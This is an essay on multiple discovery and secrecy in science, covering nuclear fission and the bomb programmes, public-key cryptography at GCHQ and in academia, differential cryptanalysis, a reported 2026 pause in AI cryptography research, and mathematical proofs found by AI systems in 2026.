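| 26 January | Bohr and Fermi announce the discovery at a conference in Washington |
| 28 January | Teams at Johns Hopkins University and the Carnegie Institution detect the fragments |
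| 31 January | A team at Berkeley does the same |

Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, but the electric charge of a large nucleus cancels most of that tension, so a little extra energy can stretch the nucleus until it divides. They estimated the energy released in two ways. The first estimate, based on the electrical repulsion between the two halves, was about 200 million electronvolts. The second was based on how much more tightly particles are bound in medium-sized nuclei than in uranium. The difference is roughly 0.9 million electronvolts per particle, or about 210 million for the 236 particles in the most common fissioning nucleus. By comparison, a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per atom.

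*An Act of Creation* (Stuewer, 2013) traces the explanation of fission to a recombination of two lines of research that had used the liquid-drop picture separately. Meitner knew the Berlin work on the energy stored in nuclei, and Frisch knew the Copenhagen work on how nuclei vibrate. Bohr understood as soon as Frisch told him, and Frisch remembered him exclaiming, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At Berkeley, J. Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) recounts that he saw the pulses produced by fission a few hours later and within minutes was suggesting that it should also release neutrons.

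The rapid confirmations show that the experiment was easy, but they were not independent discoveries, because all the American teams had heard the news from Europe. Pearson thinks Frisch's test would have been no harder in 1935. The tools and most of the ideas were therefore available for years, and at least three strong groups were working on uranium, but they all shared an assumption that they had no reason to doubt. The earlier calculation, in which a hundred searchers with a 1 per cent chance each will probably succeed, does not apply here because it assumes that their failures are independent. A fourth group with the same assumption might have achieved very little.

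However, others would probably have discovered fission soon without Hahn and Strassmann. The Paris group already had lanthanum that it could not explain, and Pearson believes a reminder of Noddack's paper would soon have led Savić to the answer.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the danger of nuclear technology, but his main attempt at secrecy failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a case study by Katja Grace to check his reputation as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

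In 1933 Szilard realised that if a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could set off another nucleus. After ten steps there would be 1,024 (2¹⁰) reactions for every one at the start. He patented the idea of a chain reaction and had the British government keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard went on testing elements but had not quite reached uranium when he heard about fission. In the last days of 1938 he had even asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, and a month later he cabled to cancel the request.

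Nobody could have kept fission itself secret by then. Bohr had promised Frisch to say nothing until Frisch's paper was in press. The promise was meant only to protect Frisch's credit, and Bohr forgot to mention it to his travelling companion, who described the discovery to physicists at Princeton on the day they landed. On 27 January, the day after Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery in Washington, John Dunning of the Columbia team wrote in his notebook that the team had agreed to keep its result "rigorously quiet". By that date Hahn and Strassmann's paper had been on sale in Germany for three weeks, which is a simpler explanation of why suppression had no chance than Badash and colleagues' view that ideas occur when their time is ripe.

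Physicists did not yet know whether fission releases neutrons, or how many, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission work in Paris, that it might be necessary to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi, who had answered the same idea with "Nuts!", wrote to Joliot two days later and mentioned only that he was working on fission.

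The French assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing to find the neutrons, but Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment, at Columbia. Both groups detected neutrons by mid-March. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for secrecy, and Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. But the French published before Szilard could cable them. He argued that the number of neutrons was still worth hiding.

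On 31 March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris a plan meant to let physicists keep their results secret without losing priority. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but not print them, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, as did a rival American team. Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it.

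Joliot's group refused in early April. They believed in open science, and they expected somebody else to publish and take the credit, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that an American team had already announced their own result. Voluntary silence is fragile because every group has to keep it. If six laboratories each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent.

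On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and on 29 April German scientists met to set up what became known as the Uranium Club, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Weart concludes that Szilard's campaign came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously". The second judgement is questionable because the French paper also prompted the British work, and Germany never built a bomb. Silence would probably have slowed both sides, and nobody can say which it would have slowed more.

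### What the silence of 1940 hid and revealed

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Szilard began withholding papers in the United States in February 1940, starting with one of his own. That spring Fermi and a colleague found that carbon, which is cheap and plentiful, would work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. Later in 1940 German scientists tested carbon themselves, wrongly rejected it, and chose a rare material they never had enough of.

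Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans had already thought of carbon, so if he is right, the secrecy was valuable because it left their mistake uncorrected. Scientific American's *Why the world needs more Leo Szilards* attributes the setback to the Germans' failure to obtain good enough carbon, and the published figure might have made them look for better material. But the German project, with perhaps a thousand people, was also far too small to build a bomb quickly.

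In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that predicted a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Three weeks later two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of the element that decays into it, because they had not realised it was relevant to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. Because the committee saw every paper, the system no longer depended on authors recognising that their results were dangerous.

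The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing, and he inferred that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes undergoes fission without being struck by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet project's leader, as saying that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the American project existed. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but too few to hide the change from someone who knew the field.

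Flerov's letter may not have mattered much. The historian David Holloway says that a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had already reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941 (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation). Officials did nothing at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived. According to a review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. The silence revealed that a project existed, but the technical detail came from spies.

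### Independent ideas, espionage and proof that it worked

Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany all considered building a bomb during the war. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, two Soviet physicists had independently calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than most people thought. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had reached a similar conclusion in Britain in 1940. Both calculations used a method that Peierls had published openly. The Germans could have read the same paper, but they never worked the problem out properly. Historians disagree about whether Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, misunderstood the problem or had little wish to pursue it.

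Heisenberg was a prisoner in England when the BBC reported at six o'clock on 6 August 1945 that Hiroshima had been bombed, and he did not believe it. By the nine o'clock news he and his colleagues had accepted it and were discussing how much material a bomb would need. They had learned from the news that a bomb could be built, though not how to build one.

Knowing that a weapon works can decide whether a programme is worth its cost to a government. Suppose a state values a weapon at three times the programme's cost. If its advisers put the chance of success at 20 per cent, the expected return is only 0.6 times the cost, and the state should decline. Once another country has used the weapon, the chance of success may be close to 100 per cent and the expected return about three times the cost. In May 1945 the Soviet project's leaders were asking for another 400 people for their main laboratory.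 Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had made it a crash programme. He was also reacting to a new threat, so knowing that the bomb worked was only part of the reason.

The Soviet bomb tested in August 1949 relied on espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, had passed on a detailed description, and the Soviets followed the American route while checking everything themselves. Holloway thinks their physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly. In late 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania began to reconstruct how the bomb worked using only public information. According to Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012), they started from the government's official report and extrapolated from it. Their work suggests that others could also have filled in many of the missing ideas, although building a bomb takes much more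 than understanding how it works.

The hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from joining light nuclei, is better evidence of independent discovery. Intelligence about American work first aroused Soviet interest in it, but Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the early designs Fuchs passed on did not work. The Americans found the decisive idea in early 1951 and the Soviets found it in early 1954, apparently without learning anything useful from the American test of 1952. Fuchs had given the Soviets one ingredient of the solution in the 1940s, but having it was not enough, because neither side understood its importance at the time.

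The physicist Hans Bethe called the American discovery accidental. Teller, who shared the credit for it, thought others could well have reached it from the earlier work. The Soviet result supports Teller, since a second group found the idea within three years, but that group started with some of the same ideas and knew its rivals were working on the problem.

Other countries followed:

| Country | First fission test | First full thermonuclear test | Head start |
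|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | British research and refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | Espionage |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | Staff from the American wartime project |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | A few scientists from wartime work in Canada |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | Soviet help until 1960 |

These five discoveries were not independent. Every country after the first also knew that a fission bomb was possible, so the later successes can't show how soon a country would have tried without that knowledge.

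### Ore and factories

By Weart's list, physicists had most of the basic ideas for a fission bomb by the spring of 1940, about sixteen months after the discovery of fission. The first test came more than five years later. Political hesitation and hard design problems took some of that time, but most of the work was industrial. The roles of ideas and industry are easier to separate in the Soviet case. Moscow had the British report for almost four years before Hiroshima but made slow progress, with few people and very little uranium. Once Stalin gave the project priority, building a bomb took four more years.

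In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists searching defeated Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, and the atomic project's scientific leader estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. About half mined or searched for uranium, over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

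With the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, the missing idea held back the Soviets and the Americans more than materials did, because both already had a nuclear industry. The Soviets spent years on a design that could not work, but once they had the right idea, they tested a bomb in less than two years, as the Americans had.

Materials were also easier to control than ideas, though the control was never complete. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet prospectors then found large deposits in East Germany and Central Asia, because nobody had searched hard for uranium before it became valuable. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspectors have tracked nuclear material and visited the plants that handle it. They don't try to control what physicists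 know, and their methods wouldn't work for a discovery that needs no rare materials, such as a new kind of code.

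## Public-key cryptography, found in secret and again in public

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange coded messages, even if someone else records everything they send. It requires only a computer and some number theory. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked it out in secret in the 1970s, and American academics who knew nothing of this worked it out again within a few years. GCHQ did not reveal its part until December 1997, so the case is an unusually good test of how soon others will make the same discovery independently.

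### How public keys work

With older ciphers, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which someone has to deliver beforehand. According to Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*, military users often talked without encryption because they had no time to set up a secure connection. Companies that wanted to do business over computer networks had a harder problem, since many had never dealt with each other.

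One solution is a key exchange. Suppose Anna and Ben agree openly on the numbers 2 and 29. Anna secretly picks 5, calculates 2⁵ = 32, divides by 29 and sends Ben the remainder, 3. Ben secretly picks 12, calculates 2¹² = 4,096, divides by 29 and sends Anna the remainder, 7. Anna then raises Ben's 7 to the power 5, Ben raises Anna's 3 to the power 12, and both divide by 29. Both get a remainder of 16, because both have in effect calculated 2⁶⁰, and they can use 16 as their key. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 29, 3 and 7 but neither of the secret powers. With numbers this small, anyone could find the powers by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

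The other main method relies on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. Ben picks the primes 3 and 11 and announces their product, 33. To send him the number 4, Anna calculates 4³³, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Because Ben knows the two primes, he can work out the exponent that reverses this, 17. He calculates 31¹⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4.

### The secret discovery and the public one

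James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ that protects British communications, and he began with the armed forces' difficulty in managing huge numbers of keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication was impossible without a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do without one. A 1944 report from the Bell Telephone laboratory changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line to mask the speech, then subtract it. The receiver needed no key because he took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary ciphers could work the same way, and within a few minutes he proved that they could in principle.

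Ellis's proof, which he circulated inside GCHQ in January 1970, used look-up tables far too large to build. He was weak in number theory and left the search for a practical version to others, who took almost four years to find one. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had just joined, heard about the problem from a colleague in 1973 and solved it in about half an hour. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, then found two more schemes, the second being the key exchange.

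In the autumn of 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, reached the idea by another route. He knew that certain functions could protect a computer's passwords even after someone had broken into it, and he asked whether two machines could also set up a new key after losing the old one. Merkle recounts in *Public-Key Cryptography* that he proposed this as a course project and his teacher rejected it, so he dropped the course but kept working.

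In Merkle's first method, one user sends a large batch of puzzles, the other solves one at random, and both use the key hidden in it. An eavesdropper has to work through the batch to find the right puzzle. Merkle's *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* shows that the eavesdropper's work grows as the square of the users' work. If each user does a million steps in a second, an eavesdropper with the same equipment needs about a trillion steps, or nearly 12 days, which is much less protection than the later systems gave.

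He submitted the paper to a computing journal in August 1975. An anonymous expert replied that it was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking", and in October the editor wrote that she would not publish it in that form. She was also troubled that it cited no earlier literature, though none existed. The journal published it in April 1978. By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford had published the general idea and the key exchange, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had described the system now known as RSA.

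| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public research | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages need no shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Under 5 years |
| | | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange with powers | Williamson, report of 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months between papers |

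### How good the evidence is

Because GCHQ published nothing, publication could not have stopped the other discoverers, as Merton's defenders could always claim in other cases. The public discoverers also had no news to follow up, unlike the American teams that confirmed fission after hearing about it from Europe.

The secret and public discoveries also count as the same by a strict standard. In RSA the receiver chooses the power for the sender to use, whereas in Cocks's version it is always the product of the primes. In the example above, if Ben chose 7 instead of 33, Anna would send 16 and Ben would recover her number with the power 3. Ellis calls such differences superficial. He says Diffie and Hellman's key exchange was identical to Williamson's, except that they required the number corresponding to 29 to be prime.

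GCHQ itself supplied the evidence that it discovered public-key cryptography first, and the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned its account. But GCHQ has since released Ellis's 1970 papers, as The Aperiodical reported in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Diffie also accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

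The key exchange is the weakest of the three cases. Williamson apparently had it well before he wrote it up, but his report is dated two months after Diffie and Hellman presented their first paper on the subject at a conference in New York. The written record therefore can't rule out that the public work influenced his report, though it clearly did not influence Ellis or Cocks.

Merkle's proposal came less than five years after Ellis's proof. If outsiders together had a 10 per cent chance of finding the idea each year, they would find it that soon about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if the yearly chance were 2.5 per cent. The short gap fits the higher rate better, which is a little surprising, because experts had not thought the discovery possible. But computer networks were spreading, which gave people a growing reason to work on the problem of keys.

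The case is much weaker evidence of how long secrets usually last. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal such work only when secrecy no longer benefits them. Secrecy had stopped benefiting GCHQ because academics had found and published the same methods. If GCHQ made other discoveries that nobody has repeated, they are probably still secret.

### What each side lacked

GCHQ knew from 1970 that a solution existed, but few people there could work on it, and getting from Ellis's proof to a practical system took three years and ten months. After Diffie and Hellman published their full account in November 1976, anybody could work on the problem, and the MIT group had RSA within five months. Cocks solved the problem at GCHQ in half an hour, which suggests that GCHQ had needed to put the question to someone new with the right background.

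Outsiders began with less than GCHQ had. In *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, a 2005 talk, Merkle recalled that the problem had no terminology in 1974 and that talking to people about it caused confusion. But the outsiders went further in some respects. The US Department of Defense's *WHITFIELD DIFFIE CRYPTOLOGIC ICONOCLAST* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message, and Ellis does not claim that GCHQ had them first. Ellis also concedes that GCHQ did not anticipate a later system by Merkle and Hellman, though that system's security turned out to be weak.

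### Differential cryptanalysis

Another secret discovery, differential cryptanalysis, stayed hidden for longer. It is a general way to study a cipher by comparing how it treats pairs of slightly different messages. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir published it in 1990. They noticed that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had adopted in the 1970s, resisted the method surprisingly well, while slightly altered versions did not.

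*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained the reason. Coppersmith was on the IBM team that designed DES around 1974. The team already knew about the method and designed DES so that an attacker using it would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of specially chosen messages. At a million bytes a second, just collecting them would take about 32 years. IBM kept quiet after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, because explaining the design would have revealed the method. *How the Code Rebels Beat the Government* (Levy, 2001) reports that IBM had found the method independently and that the NSA apparently knew it already. The method was therefore discovered three times, with about sixteen years between the second and third discoveries.

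The longer lag probably reflects how few people were looking. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse DES when IBM submitted it. IBM found the method within a few years of taking up cryptography, so it can't have been far beyond the reach of a capable team with a reason to study ciphers.

The secrecy also had drawbacks. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that scientists outside government worried about how strong DES was and how officials had chosen it. Schneier notes that the NSA had altered the cipher and cut its key length by more than half. Critics could see that a shorter key made DES weaker, but they could not know that other parts of the design made it stronger. Designers of other ciphers did not know which weakness to guard against, and Biham and Shamir later found that weakness in several of those ciphers.

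### The NSA and the academics

The NSA had little legal power over university research, and it mostly tried to restrict that research with rules written for other purposes. According to Levy, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in July 1977 to warn that publishing papers on cryptography, or presenting them to foreigners at conferences, might break arms export controls. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could go ahead, and at a conference that October Hellman presented his students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the legal risk. RSA was already public, because *Scientific American* had described it in August.

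In 1978 the government used a 1951 law that lets it order inventors, under threat of prison, to keep a patent application secret. It sent one order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and another to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

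Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried to reach an agreement. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication and be free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, but those who did not faced no penalty, and public research kept growing. The fission committee of 1940 had a much stronger position because the journals sent it every relevant paper and most of the authors shared its fear of Germany.

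In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and failed again (Reuters, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026).

### The pause of 2026

Some AI-assisted research of this kind appeared openly, including Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) in July and its papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption systems, on 30 November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that companies privately told the government about more sensitive results. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were progressing much faster than they had expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things,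 that China might steal the work.

On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request a day later. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei is less sure that all three did.

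The companies published a joint statement on 5 December, which mentions neither a request nor a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They say that while testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to prevent both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

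The statement describes a multiple discovery, but outsiders can't judge how independent the discoveries were. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so nobody else can calculate how far apart the discoveries were or check whether the companies found the same weaknesses. Their models also learn from much of the same published mathematics, which makes them less independent than Ellis and Merkle were.

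Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules. AI company staff would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the government was right to make such decisions.

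On 4 December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published the main argument against slowing the research, which the companies cited in their statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since people need time to assess and fix the problem. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because ciphers earn trust by surviving open attempts to break them and because she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest as well as a scientific one.

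The history only partly supports her view on containment. Academics found public-key cryptography a few years after GCHQ did, but differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years. A delay that long would be very useful to anyone who had to replace a weak system.

### Searchers, visibility and replacement

Such a long delay is much less likely now, because far more groups could make the discovery. In 1974 the public side was a few academics, most of them self-taught in the subject. In 2026 at least three American companies had models making progress on it. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If a rival kept working throughout, a 90-day lead would shrink to about a month. But the estimate is for AI in general, and a rival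 with an equally good model might work on other problems.

The target is also much easier to identify today. Ellis's colleagues had his proof, but outsiders had no sign that a solution existed. Now everyone knows which encryption systems protect the internet. In September 2026, Pimpale (2026) warned publicly in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break them. On 25 November, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he was virtually certain that the laboratories were holding back important results on deployed systems, though he was much less sure what they were. The NSA's warning on 2 December confirmed that companies had found something. Like the news of Hiroshima, it showed rivals that the search could succeed, but officials could hardly urge everyone to replace their encryption without giving a reason.

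GCHQ's secret was a new way to protect messages, not a flaw in an existing one, so nothing had to be replaced. IBM built the safeguards into DES before the government adopted the cipher. The 2026 findings concern systems already in use worldwide. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the first post-quantum standards appeared in 2024 and that governments have set deadlines for switching to them that run to 2035. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green had seen an advantage in this timing, because AI could test the new systems while the switch was still under way (comment reposted by Willison, 2026).

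Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. That could still take up to 207 days from their statement, more than twice the supposed Chinese lag. Other organisations will need longer. The NSA (2026) warns that some devices have cryptography built into hardware or basic software that may be impossible to update, so their owners will have to replace them. It adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption can't protect messages already recorded, so their privacy depends on nobody exploiting the weakness while their contents still matter.

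## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

The companies that held back their findings on encryption published a lot of other mathematics in 2026. Between May and November, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so they contain a fuller record of what went into a discovery than a paper's reference list does. In three cases, two groups reached the same result at almost the same time.

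### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly an inch apart. Nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that with many dots, a finer grid in which an inch spans several squares gives slightly more pairs.

Suppose an inch is √65 grid steps. By Pythagoras's theorem, two dots are an inch apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical distances add up to 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every dot far enough from the edge has 16 partners, instead of the four it would have if an inch were one step. The two sums come from factoring 65. With *i* standing for √−1, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives 4 + 7*i* or 8 − *i*, depending on the factors chosen. Each further prime that factors this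 way doubles the number of partners, but it also makes an inch more grid steps long, so the grid has to be bigger. The gain grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found one that does. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model first built a grid in a higher-dimensional space, with symmetries that put many more pairs at the same distance. It then mapped this grid onto the plane while keeping those pairs an inch apart. The tools came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems like the one containing *i*. They were well known, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like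 an amazing mathematician".

Experts disagreed about why people had missed the counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the mathematicians who checked the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Most experts had believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. If Wood is correct, the case resembles fission, which several strong groups missed because they shared an assumption. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto put more weight on persistence, since an AI system can continue with long, unpromising calculations that would discourage a person. Wood's claim is easier to make in hindsight, but both explanations could be true.

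Will Sawin soon improved the arrangement, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. Wood found that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature, and such omissions make an AI proof look more original than it is.

A shared mistake delayed at least one other discovery. An AI system found a geometric structure on the six-dimensional sphere that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that without AI, mathematicians alive today might never have learned the answer.

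### A new code for Unique Games

The best candidate for a new ingredient is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a colouring puzzle on a network. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because you can guess one colour and follow the links. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if a few rules may fail. Unless P = NP, no fast method could then tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles in which hardly any can. P = NP would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

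Hardness proofs of this kind usually write a proposed solution in a redundant code, so that checking a few random places exposes most false solutions. Researchers had used several such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". OpenAI released its proof on 6 October. That night the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, sent her husband her reactions, which Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction.

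Moshkovitz was giving her first impression of a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. Experts may later recognise familiar parts in the construction, as chemists do in a high-temperature superconductor. She also thought there might be a proof using a more natural code, in which case the new code was not necessary for the result. Even with those reservations, her description is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems only rearrange what they have read.

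### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the simplest version by comparing the primes with a game of chance in which each whole number *x* has a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the expected number by no more than about √*n*. For the first million numbers, the expected number is about 78,630 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference, about 130, is well below √1,000,000 = 1,000.

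Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, defined by the sum 1/1*ˢ* + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* and so on. The sum converges only for some values of *s*, but the function extends to nearly all complex numbers. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the function carries information about the primes because it is also a product with one factor for each prime. The hypothesis is that all the function's important zeros lie on a single line.

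OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts every such zero within 3/8 of that line. This limits the error in the count of primes to roughly *n*^(7/8). For *n* = 10¹⁶ that is about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million under the full hypothesis. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had long expected that even this weaker result would take new concepts.

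On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the announcement, which traces the argument to the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had found a new way to prove an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In outline:

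1. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree 120 has at most 120 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times there can be at most 12 solutions.
2. To make zeros repeat, one uses derivatives, which polynomials have and whole numbers do not. This had kept the method from working on the original hypothesis.
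3. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero.
4. Claude proposed linking √*X* lifts in a chain to handle a sum over the primes up to *X*. For a million, that means a chain of 1,000 lifts.
5. The goal is an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes and their powers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, derives the hypothesis from this bound and two estimates for Dirichlet characters, which are repeating patterns that number theorists use to sort primes by their remainders.

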